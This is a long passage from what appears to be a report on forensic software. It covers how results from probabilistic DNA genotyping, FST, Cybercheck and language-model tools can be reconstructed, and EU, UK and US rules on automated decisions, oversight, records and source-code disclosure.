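A system that decides on its own has no analyst to notice that "airbnb" is a common word. Suppose the Geneva program had merged linked cases into series automatically. Its 15,400 comparisons correspond to every possible pair of 176 addresses. If 597 links fell at random among those addresses, almost all of them would end up in one connected group, and even the 225 links at the higher threshold would connect about 90% of them. Real links gather around common words and names, so the result might be less extreme, but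 police could still end up investigating a large number of unrelated cases as the work of one gang. The threshold of 0.44 makes sense only because an analyst removes the false links.

Before such a program could decide by itself, its developers would have to specify what an analyst now works out case by case: which words are common, which hypothesis the program tests, how much worse a false link is than a missed one, and which pairs it should refer to a person. A system that decides therefore needs more explicit rules in advance than one that recommends. It also needs to keep a fuller record of each case, because there is no analyst who might remember, for example, that an address came from a handwritten statement.

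A recommending system needs a record that its user can understand in the time available. In Spichiger and Bolle's airport scenario, an officer has to act before the flight leaves and cannot study a long list of steps. With the invented rates used earlier, the most useful fact to display would be that only about one in 1,000 flagged passengers is dangerous. A passenger who missed the flight might later want to know which file on their phone caused the alert, and the organisation could answer only if the system had recorded it.

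The amount of detail should also depend on how much harm an error does and how easily someone can undo it. When a tool hides a harmless system file from an examiner, the file's hash and the version of the database that listed it may be enough, because the examiner can restore and open the file. An automatic link that could make someone a suspect needs the original traces, the hypotheses, the score, the threshold and any known weaknesses of the method.

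A system that makes decisions should also keep the results it does not report. The Geneva program left 14,803 pairs below its threshold. A fraudster whose addresses scored 0.43 would be missed and would have no reason to contest the result. Storing all 15,400 scores would take less space than a typical photograph, and an analyst could review them if a later case showed that the threshold was too high.

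## What reconstructing a past result requires

A court may need to examine a result years after a laboratory produced it, when the analyst has left and the software has changed. "Reconstructing" the result can mean four different things, and a laboratory may be able to do some but not others. It can mean reading what the laboratory did, rerunning the same program and getting the same answer, recomputing the answer by an independent method, or explaining why the answer came out as it did.

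### Reading, rerunning, recomputing and explaining

For the DNA swab from the kitchen window, the software calculated a likelihood ratio of about 39 for the suspect at one locus. If the case file records the program, the number of contributors and the two propositions, a reader can follow what the analyst did. Rerunning the calculation also requires the instrument's data file and a working copy of the program, which the laboratory may no longer have.

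If the laboratory kept both and the program gives 39 again, this shows only that its output is repeatable, since an error in the code would produce the same wrong number both times. Recomputing the LR with a different program, or with new code based on the published method, is a better check. But a method that ignores peak heights would give 31, so whoever does the check has to decide beforehand how much disagreement to accept.

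Two programs can also agree without anyone knowing why. For the swab, the stored intermediate values show that the LR depends mainly on how rare the suspect's genotype is, which a reader could not see from the final ratio alone.

A laboratory can sometimes explain a result that it can't rerun. If an old email shows that somebody swapped two tubes, the laboratory knows why the result was wrong even if the software no longer exists.

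### What the laboratory has to keep

| Record | To read | To rerun | To recompute | To explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | A description | The exact file | The exact file | The exact file |
| Software and model version | Name and number | A working copy | A full account of the method | The code or a full account of the method |
| Settings and thresholds | Values | Values | Values | Values and the reasons for them |
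| Random seed | Not needed | Value | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reference data | Name and date | An exact copy | An exact copy | An exact copy |
| Intermediate outputs | Not needed | Useful as a check | Useful for finding where two programs part | Essential |
| Human changes | What, who, when and why | The files before and after | The files before and after | What, who, when and why |

Laboratories may find human changes the hardest to track, because many happen before the main program runs. A DNA analyst reviews the peaks and deletes those that seem to be artefacts, which are false peaks created by the process. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, write that the largest input error they have noted for the program STRmix is an artefact that the analyst failed to remove. An analyst can also remove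 a real peak. If the laboratory keeps only the edited file, nobody can tell whether a missing peak was deleted or was never there.

### Why the same DNA program gives slightly different answers

STRmix uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with a guess about who contributed which alleles and how much DNA each person left. It then makes small random changes to the guess and tends to keep those that make it explain the peaks better. After many steps, each genotype's weight is the share of time the program has spent on it. The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so the same seed, input, version and settings should give the same result. A new seed gives slightly different weights and a slightly different LR.

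The size of the difference depends mainly on how often the program visits the suspect's genotype. Suppose it takes 100,000 independent samples. A genotype with a weight of 0.6 turns up about 60,000 times, with a typical random error of 0.3%. A genotype with a weight of 0.00015 turns up about 15 times, with a typical error of 26%. Errors of 26% at each of ten loci would typically shift the combined LR by a factor of a little over two. A genotype with a weight of 0.00001 would not turn up in about 37% of runs. A real program needs more steps to reach the same precision, because each step starts from the last and so they are not independent.

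For most mixtures, LRs from repeated STRmix runs probably vary by less than a factor of ten. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally gave LRs within a factor of ten of each other for mixtures. That gap includes differences between the two models as well as STRmix's random variation, so the random variation alone should usually be smaller. Larger differences occur, especially when the suspect's genotype fits badly. Kalafut and colleagues, who include STRmix developers, say the program has low precision for LRs below one.

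Some laboratories have accepted more variation than this. In slides from 2013, Cybergenetics, the company behind the program TrueAllele, counted match statistics as concordant if they were within two log units, a factor of 100, so results of 10,000 and 1,000,000 would agree. A laboratory should set its tolerance before a rerun, because afterward it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

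### When a newer version reverses the result

Rerunning an old case on current software can change the result substantially. *Regression test of various versions of STRmix* (Bright, Morawitz and colleagues, 2022) compared versions 2.5 and 2.9 on 71 DNA mixtures of known origin. Most of the 178 likelihood ratios (LRs) for true contributors were similar, but the researchers looked closely at four that were not. In three of these, version 2.5 gave a true contributor an LR of 0, which rules the person out. Version 2.9 gave those three people LRs of about 100 million, 25 million and 1.

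A full record can explain a result such as the LR of 25 million. At one locus, the mixture had a small peak for allele 7 beside a tall one for allele 8. The small peak was 12% as high as the tall one, while stutter there would normally be about 2%, so neither version treated it as stutter. Version 2.5 treated it as definitely a real allele from the minor contributor. The true contributor had no allele 7, so their LR at that locus was 0. The program multiplies the LRs from all the loci, so the overall LR was also 0. Version 2.9 gave a weight of 0.00015 to the possibility that the peak was stray DNA, which kept the LR at that locus above 0 and let the evidence from the other loci count.

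The two final figures alone would look completely contradictory, but someone who also had the results for each locus could find the peak responsible in minutes. Bright and colleagues argue that validation of earlier versions still applies to later ones, except for the unusual profiles that the changes were meant to handle. This is reasonable for most casework, but a case that someone asks a court to reopen may well involve one of those profiles.

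### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

Bright and colleagues could compare the versions because they knew what had changed, but defence lawyers in New York did not know that the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) had changed at all. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed FST in 2010 to calculate LRs for DNA mixtures, and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes what happened when outsiders finally examined it.

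The public record of FST was incomplete. The laboratory had published its method, testified about it under oath and tested it on 439 mixtures of known origin, and a state commission had approved it on the basis of that test. However, the laboratory took FST offline almost as soon as it went live in April 2011, modified it and brought it back in June without telling the commission. For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the source code. When a federal judge ordered it to hand over the code in 2016, the experts found an undisclosed function.

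The function added up the frequencies of the alleles seen at each locus. If the total was at least 97% in any of four reference populations, FST dropped the locus. The total should never exceed 100%, but it sometimes did, and the function seems to have been a quick way around the problem.

Dropping such a locus can remove evidence that helps a defendant. If the mixture contains nearly every common allele, most people will fit it, so a suspect's failure to fit is evidence that they did not contribute. Suppose the other loci give a combined LR of 40 and this one gives 0.05. With this locus included, the total is 2, which the laboratory called "limited" support. Without it, the total is 40, or "moderate" support.

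Rerunning FST would not have revealed the dropped locus, because the program would have dropped it again each time. Reading the published method would have been misleading, because it described a different calculation. An independent program based on that method might have exposed the discrepancy, but some of the values it needed were embedded in FST's code.

Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function switched on and off. This only approximated the original program, whose code had not been released. They found that 104 of the 439 validation mixtures (23.7%) triggered the function. The laboratory's assistant director had said in 2017 that the change did not affect the method, which is hard to reconcile with the function removing data from almost a quarter of the laboratory's own test samples.

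The direction of the effect is less clear. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function pushed results towards inclusion for people who had not contributed. They base this on all four LRs that FST calculates, one for each population, but the laboratory reported only the lowest. In their table for the lowest LRs, 43 of 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors moved to a category more favourable to inclusion and 73 moved the other way. There were 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, though not all involved the same people. The test therefore strongly supports disclosing the change but only weakly supports the idea that it systematically harmed defendants, even though it pushed a few people's results towards inclusion.

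A judge later made the code public at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. SOFREP's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab’s software for analyzing DNA evidence* quotes a critic who said that everyone with an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was. That is true only if the laboratory, NYC OCME, also kept the input for the person's case. The laboratory has since documented a change of software more openly. Before using STRmix 2.7 in casework, it wrote up its own tests of the program, including a list of changes to the model.

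### Two programs and one plastic bag

In *United States v Sandoval*, a federal drug case in California, the record was good enough for several teams to recompute the result, but they still disagreed about what it meant. The defence had a plastic drug package tested for DNA. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of between 1/1.2 million and 1/16.7 million, depending on the reference population, while STRmix gave 1/24. Both results pointed away from the defendant, but TrueAllele's was at least 50,000 times stronger.

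Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, described the case in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023). He argued that such different results raise the concern that one or both programs may be untrustworthy. Developers of both programs replied that the inputs had differed. The laboratory ran STRmix only on peaks at least 40 units high, which left 24. TrueAllele has no such threshold and used 210, according to Perlin, Butt and Wilson's *Commentary on* Thompson's article (2024). Perlin's company makes TrueAllele.

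Both teams then reran STRmix with other settings.

| Run | Lowest peak used | Contributors assumed | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the case | 40 | 2 | 1/24 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 90 | Not stated | 1/3.35 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 20 | Not stated | 1/30.5 million |
| Perlin and colleagues | 10 | Not stated | 1/4.8 million |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 1/125,000 |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 1/20 |
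| Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 1/4 |

With a threshold of 10, STRmix came within a factor of four of TrueAllele's 1/1.2 million. Perlin and colleagues conclude that the difference in data explains the difference in results, and the reruns support this. Their claim that more data gave more information does not hold at every step, since lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks but made the LR about six times weaker.

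The assumed number of contributors matters just as much. Perlin and colleagues describe the sample as a two-person mixture. If their run at a threshold of 10 assumed two people, adding a third changed the LR from 1/4.8 million to 1/4, a factor of more than a million. This is far larger than the random variation between runs, so a laboratory's reasons for assuming two contributors are more important to record than its random seed.

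Kalafut and colleagues point out that agreement between the programs doesn't show that either is right. Some of the peaks between 10 and 40 units may be noise, and if so, both programs could be drawing the same wrong conclusion from them. Analysts can find out which settings work best by testing them on samples of known origin. For this reason, Kalafut and colleagues reject Thompson's advice to repeat a case with different thresholds. The analyst would have many LRs, no way to choose between them and a temptation to pick the most convenient.

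The reruns are a good test of how robust the result was, as Thompson intended. Every run in the table supports the defendant not having contributed, which is reassuring, but the strength of that support varies enormously. If the other evidence made the odds 100 to 1 that he had contributed, an LR of 1/24 would reduce them to about 4 to 1, while an LR of 1/1.2 million would reduce them to 1 to 12,000. A laboratory could avoid selecting the result it prefers by choosing the alternative settings in advance, reporting the LR from its validated settings and disclosing the other LRs.

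Even with so much documentation, some basic facts are hard to establish. Kalafut and colleagues at one point give the reported STRmix result as 0.11, or about 1/9, instead of 1/24. The analyst had reported a lower bound, so 0.11 may be the central estimate, but Kalafut and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also say that the hearing on the DNA evidence ended without a ruling, whereas Cybergenetics (2025) calls the challenge unsuccessful. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement, so the case never went to trial.

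Programs can also differ in the direction of their results. In *New York v Hillary*, STRmix gave an LR of about 300,000 in favour of inclusion. In an email that Kalafut and colleagues quote, TrueAllele's developer reported no statistical support for a match. Kalafut and colleagues suggest that different thresholds may again be the reason. Without the input files and settings from both runs, a court could not tell whether the difference came from the thresholds or from a fault in one of the programs.

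### What the practitioner thought before the output

Kalafut and colleagues want an analyst to look at the profile and compare it with the suspect's before running the software. They think this step already supported exclusion for the plastic bag, and that no LR was really needed. But they concluded this after the results were known, so it can't show what an analyst would have concluded without them.

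A note the original analyst made before running the program would be better evidence. Suppose the analyst writes at 10:00 that there are two contributors and that the suspect does not fit. The program gives a likelihood ratio of 1/24 at 10:40, and the analyst changes the number of contributors to three at 11:00. A reader can see that the change came after the result and can look for a good reason. If the file contains only the final settings, three contributors looks like an ordinary assumption.

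The note also helps show whether the program and the analyst agreed independently. The laboratory should store the note so the analyst can add to it but not overwrite it, because people easily misremember what they thought before they knew the answer.

### Cybercheck

Outsiders could eventually analyze FST's code because the laboratory had kept it, but they could not do the same with Cybercheck. Its maker, Global Intelligence, told police that the software used public online data to show where a suspect's devices had been. According to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, police forces considered or agreed to pay between $11,000 and $35,000 for it. The city of Akron, Ohio, paid $25,000 for a package that included 50 cases.

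Somebody shot three people in Akron on 2 August 2020. The AI Incident Database records that Cybercheck placed a suspect at the scene on 20 August, with a claimed accuracy of 93.13%. The company later issued a corrected report. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a forensics firm in an Akron murder case, apparently the same one, found that Cybercheck had produced two identical reports with different dates.

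The wrong date may have been a typing error. A log of the search would have settled this by showing when the device connected, what it connected to, and where the information came from, but the police had only the reports. If the accuracy figure stayed the same when the date changed by 18 days, it can hardly have measured how likely the suspect was to have been there on that day.

It is also unclear what 93.13% could mean. If the company had tested the software on known cases, it would have needed roughly 25 million of them to be sure of the figure to within 0.01 percentage points. The decimals make the number look like a measurement, but a court would need to know what the company had counted.

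WIRED reviewed hundreds of pages of court filings, testimony and police records. Its article, also in the AI Incident Database, reports that Cybercheck had provided evidence in high-profile cases that was either demonstrably wrong or impossible to verify by other means. Open source intelligence specialists told WIRED that much of the information in the reports could not have come from public data alone. Ohio prosecutors eventually decided not to use Cybercheck reports in several murder cases.

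Some results may still have been correct, but a correct report and a wrong one would look the same, so a court had no basis for relying on either. Police may also have acted on a report long before anyone challenged it. In New York State, police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint about a murder committed 20 years earlier. *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports that prosecutors had concerns about the evidence and that it might not be usable in court.

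### Language models in digital forensics

A digital forensics practitioner can ask a large language model to write a program that searches a disk, or to read the evidence and report what it contains. Results from the first approach are much easier to reconstruct. Once the practitioner has saved the program, anyone can inspect it, rerun it and compare it with an established tool, even if the model would not write the same program again.

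A program written by a language model can still perform poorly. *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) tested five models by having them write code that searches a disk image for text, then comparing the results with known answers from NIST. It used 121 test cases, two programming languages, two levels of user expertise and ten attempts at each combination, for 4,840 tests per model and 24,200 in total. None of the models performed satisfactorily. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but laboratories can still use the same tests on any new model.

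When the model reads the evidence itself, its answers can change from one run to the next. A language model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely options. If each of 500 choices had a one in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, two answers would match word for word about 61% of the time. Most differences would be harmless, but a change from "deleted" to "not found" in a summary could change an investigation. Reducing the randomness helps, but small differences can remain because a provider's computers may round numbers differently depending on how they group requests.

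The wording of a request can also change the result. The prompt "list suspicious messages about the meeting" may return a different set from "list messages about the meeting", and it implies that there is something to find. In AutoDFBench, the prompts varied across the ten attempts, so a difference between two attempts could come from the wording or from chance. A laboratory could separate the two by writing five versions of a request and running each one ten times. If the answers differ more between versions than within them, the wording is affecting the answers.

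Many laboratories would use a model that runs on the provider's computers. The provider may update the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the model's name. A practitioner who repeats a request six months later and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is chance or an update. Running a fixed set of questions every week would reveal some updates, but identical answers would not prove that nothing had changed.

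AutoDFBench stores its prompts, settings, results, response times and the amount of text processed in a database. Wickramasekara and colleagues say that this allows others to repeat an experiment under identical conditions. This is realistic for a model that runs on the laboratory's own computers, such as Llama 3, if the laboratory also keeps the model's files. For a remote model, the database keeps the prompts and results but not the model, so once the provider withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the experiment.

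A complete log can also contain a false answer. Wickramasekara and colleagues cite work by Michelet and Breitinger in which language models drafted forensic reports from phone data and sometimes made things up. A practitioner can catch more of these mistakes if every statement in the report links to the message or file that supports it and the log shows which sentences the practitioner changed and why.

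Links of this kind do not help a practitioner check what the model left out. Suppose it reads 10,000 messages and selects 40. The log can show that the model received all 10,000, but not why it rejected 9,960 of them. A practitioner could read a random sample of the rejected messages, but if only one mattered, the sample would probably miss it, and the practitioner would have to search for it by some other means.

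## Legal rules on automated decisions, human oversight and records

The law may require a laboratory to keep the records needed to reconstruct a decision or to have a person review an output, or it may bar the laboratory from automating a decision. The rules differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. As of December 2026, some of the most detailed rules do not apply yet, and others are only drafts.

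### Whether a system may decide alone

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police and prosecutors handle personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 11 obliges member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. Member states can authorise exceptions by law, but the person affected must at least be able to obtain human intervention. Decisions based on genetic or biometric data need suitable further safeguards.

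Whether Article 11 applies depends largely on what counts as a decision. When an AFIS names a candidate, an officer will normally still decide whether to make an arrest. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts read Article 11 the same way, a face match could count as a decision wherever officers nearly always act on matches. That reading is not settled law, because the court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation, which has similar wording but does not cover police investigations.

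The EU's AI Act of 2024 is stricter about face recognition. Since February 2025, it has barred police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect solely because a live system has identified somebody. A similar ban for searches of recorded images should apply from December 2027.

British law has instead become less restrictive. Police could once make a significant decision by automated processing alone only if the law required or authorised it. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, this restriction has covered only decisions that use sensitive data, such as DNA or biometric data that identify a person, and it does not apply if the person has explicitly consented. Police could therefore rely solely on a program that links frauds by email address, but would still need legal authority to rely solely on one that matches faces. Phone data are harder to classify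 because messages can reveal someone's health, religion or politics, which are also sensitive.

The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum time or level of scrutiny. An officer who approves every match after a glance is probably not meaningfully involved, though a court would need evidence of how the officer worked before it could conclude that.

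When a system decides alone, police normally have to inform the person affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Police can skip these steps if, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The system can therefore act before anyone checks its decision, much as the Dutch DNA reports described earlier reach the police before a reporting officer signs them.

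### Human judgement in British face recognition

British courts have disagreed about how much weight to give human review. In *Bridges*, a man challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The High Court ruled for the police in 2019 and, as Kotsoglou and Oswald report, regarded human review of each match as an important safeguard. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2020, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that human review did not excuse the force from investigating whether the software was biased, and observed that people make mistakes in identification too.

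To stop and search someone, an officer generally needs reasonable grounds for suspicion with an objective basis. Kotsoglou and Oswald question whether a match provides that basis when the manufacturer or the police can set the threshold wherever they like. The answer should depend on how often matches at that threshold are correct, which the officer may not know.

The Home Office has proposed a new legal framework for the technology. According to The Stack, it conceded in its consultation paper that the current rules failed to reassure either the police or the public. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied that the framework must keep human judgement authoritative and prevent policing from being "reduced to the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". This is a reasonable legal aim, but it would not by itself make an officer's judgement accurate.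 Webster also wanted the framework to cover other organisations that try to prevent crime, since some shops already use face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters.

### The AI Act's high-risk category

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) specifies what human oversight involves for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of these systems by purpose, including AI systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" when investigating or prosecuting crimes.

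The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervision were late, which made compliance harder than legislators had expected. It also softens a duty that already applied. Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, but they must still take measures to support their learning.

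Whether an LR program falls into the high-risk category depends on four things. The first is whether it is an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A neural network that reads DNA profiles clearly qualifies, while a spreadsheet that divides 0.3 by 0.0007 does not. The status of probabilistic genotyping is less certain, because people write the statistical model but the program infers the contributors' genotypes from the peaks. Sallavaci points out that some definitions of AI cover statistical software without machine learning, and considers the Act's definition broad. Dutch public bodies have disagreed over whether Fast ID-line is AI.

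The program must also be intended for use by law enforcement or someone acting on its behalf. A police laboratory or a public institute working for prosecutors would normally qualify, but a defence expert would not. The classification depends on the purpose the developer intended, so a program sold to both sides could still be high-risk.

"Reliability" is the hardest condition to interpret. On a narrow reading, evaluating reliability means checking whether evidence is genuine. Examples in draft guidance from the European Commission include software that detects manipulated video or forged signatures. An LR instead measures how strongly evidence supports one proposition over another, and a genuine, carefully collected fingermark can have an LR of 3 or 3 million. On a broad reading, judging that support is part of judging how far a court can rely on the evidence. The broad reading fits the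 purpose of the category better, because an inflated LR can harm a defendant as much as an undetected forgery can.

Finally, the developer can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act lists tasks that may qualify, such as narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already completed and preparing for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The table applies these conditions to some uses described earlier, using the broad reading of "reliability".

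| Use of the program | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting marks by quality before an examiner looks at them | Exempt | Prepares for the examiner's assessment |
| Discarding poor marks that no examiner sees | High-risk | Determines which evidence anyone evaluates |
| Checking an examiner's opinion afterwards (Levels 1 and 2) | Exempt at Level 1, unclear at Level 2 | Follows completed human work, but at Level 2 can block the conclusion |
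| Supplying the LR behind a reported conclusion (Levels 3 to 5) | High-risk | Materially influences the outcome |
| Inferring a suspect's movements from phone data | High-risk | Probably profiles the suspect |

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding a human reviewer would not stop a program from being classed as high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The firm says that human involvement is, under the draft, a way of complying with the rules for high-risk systems. A laboratory buying software now would be prudent to assume that any program producing likelihood ratios for its reports will be high-risk.

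### Oversight by people who may miss the errors

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

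The Act adds a two-person rule only for systems that identify people remotely, such as a face recognition search. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a DNA program that only evaluates evidence. EU or national law can waive it for police where it would be disproportionate. The rule does not expressly require the second check to be blind.

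Critics object that such duties rely on people to catch a system's errors. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require. He argued that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame onto the operators. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

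The face-matching experiments described earlier support part of this criticism, since people who could overrule an accurate system overruled too many of its correct answers. But the Act also sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and testing, so it does not rely on oversight alone, and a reviewer can notice problems that those requirements might not prevent, such as a swapped image. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch or how many correct outputs they change, so a laboratory could document that its reviewers are competent and well supported without knowing whether they improve its results.

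### Logs, explanations and laboratory standards

High-risk systems will also have to record events automatically. For remote identification, the log must show when each search started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. Developers and users must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

This minimum would help an auditor more than a court reviewing an old case. In the New Jersey murder case described below, about four years passed between the shooting and the ruling on source code. The required entries also cover matches more fully than misses. If a system missed the right person, the log would not have to include the search image, so a laboratory that wanted to study missed associations would have to keep more than the Act requires.

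Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right is unlikely to help defendants before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk classification, whose rules do not apply until then. Other laws can also restrict it. A defence expert would need the program's inputs and settings, not only an explanation that it "supported" an association.

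Laboratories already have more demanding rules about individual tests. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, published in 2017, requires technical records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. If an analyst changes a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note the date, the alteration and the person responsible. A DNA laboratory that follows the standard should therefore be able to show which peaks an analyst deleted. Laboratories must also authorise, document and validate changes to the software that manages their data before using the changed version.

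Laboratories must follow ISO/IEC 17025 only when a law, regulator or customer requires it. EU law has required accreditation to the standard for laboratory work on DNA profiles since 2013 and on fingerprints since 2015. The standard does not give the defence a right to see a laboratory's records, and it largely lets each laboratory decide how long to keep them.

The ISO 21043 series covers forensic science, from collecting items to analysis, interpretation and reporting. It has been complete since 2025 and is voluntary unless someone makes it binding. Kotsoglou and Biedermann explain that Part 4 covers interpretation by human judgement and by statistical models in every discipline. Part 4 requires an LR for each pair of propositions, so a reader reconstructing a result can ask which pairs the examiner compared. However, the clause on categorical opinions discussed earlier allows examiners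 to avoid giving an LR.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has been in force since October 2023. It sets quality requirements for the forensic activities it covers, including accreditation for many of them, and practitioners must declare in their reports whether they complied. A court may take a breach into account, but a breach does not automatically make the evidence inadmissible. Courts admit expert evidence only if it has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, a test that Kotsoglou and Biedermann compare to the American one. The Criminal Procedure Rules let the other party ask for a record of any examination, measurement or test on which an expert's findings rest. These rules give defendants a better chance of finding out how a result was produced than the AI Act's minimum logs would, but no automatic right to the source code.

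### Source code in American courts

American courts have disagreed about whether defendants may inspect the code of DNA programs. In *State v. Pickett*, a murder case in New Jersey, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics. The company offered to let a defence expert read the code under restrictions, one of which made the expert liable for $1 million if they leaked it. It also argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

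In 2021, a state appeals court ordered disclosure of the program's code under a protective order covering the company's trade secrets. It reasoned that code may contain mistakes even when the published method behind it is sound, as defence experts had alleged about New York's FST. Under the ruling, courts must decide each request for code individually, considering whether it has a rational basis, how specific it is, and whether an order can protect the owner.

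Other courts have let the developer withhold its code. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code because the defendant had not shown enough need to override trade secret protection. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele without disclosure of the code. It rejected the argument that the code was a witness whom the defendant had a constitutional right to confront. The developer had testified and faced questions, but he could not show a jury what each part of the program did.

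The New Jersey court has the better argument, that validation does not make code review unnecessary, since FST's validation did not reveal its undisclosed function. However, reviewing the code would not have settled the dispute in *Sandoval*, which was about the input and settings. A defendant who had to choose might often learn more from the input file, the settings and a licence to rerun the program than from the code.

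A New Jersey appeals court applied similar reasoning to an investigative lead in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). It held that the defendant was entitled to information about the face recognition search that had led police to him, although the prosecution did not plan to use the match as evidence. A disclosure rule limited to trial evidence would not have covered the search, even though the later identifications depended on it.

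The people who prepared the data may also have to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an expert could not present an absent analyst's statements to a jury as the basis for an opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, reports that most lower courts seem to read this as barring an expert from even relying on such statements, though the question remains open. If that reading holds, prosecutors may need to call the analyst who counted the contributors as well as the expert who explains the LR. The defence could then ask the analyst about choices that cannot be explained from the program's output.

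### Proposed Rule 707

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers software that an expert relies on. It does not clearly cover software when no expert testifies, as when an officer presents the result of a face recognition search they ran but does not know how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to software output presented without an expert.

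According to the *National Law Review* article *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish the proposal in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Critics objected that the draft could subject ordinary location data and surveillance footage to expert standards, and that poorer litigants could not afford the specialists it would require. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties, particularly in criminal cases, were already presenting AI output without experts.

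In May 2026, the committee rewrote the rule but did not send it out for another round of comment. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

The accompanying note comes close to putting the argument about explicit steps into legal terms. In it, the committee tells courts to consider whether developers validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent researchers and the opposing party can get access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the method has not been shown to be reliable. But a party could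 overcome this by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies with a low error rate. Validation may therefore substitute for an explanation of the system's inner workings, but the party still needs evidence of how well the system performs.

The rule would affect fewer forensic cases than its subject suggests, because a DNA analyst or fingerprint examiner usually testifies and Rule 702 already applies. Its scope is also unclear. For example, lawyers could argue over whether a breath-alcohol reading is a "prediction" under the draft's definition. Speakers at the committee's expert panels on 15 October 2026 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

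As of December 2026, Rule 707 is neither in force nor open for comment. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Oklahoma's *Public Notice* (August 2026) lists only two evidence rules open for comment, Rules 104 and 902. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, a defendant facing machine output offered without an expert witness has to rely on the existing rules.

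### Whether judges and lawyers can use what they receive

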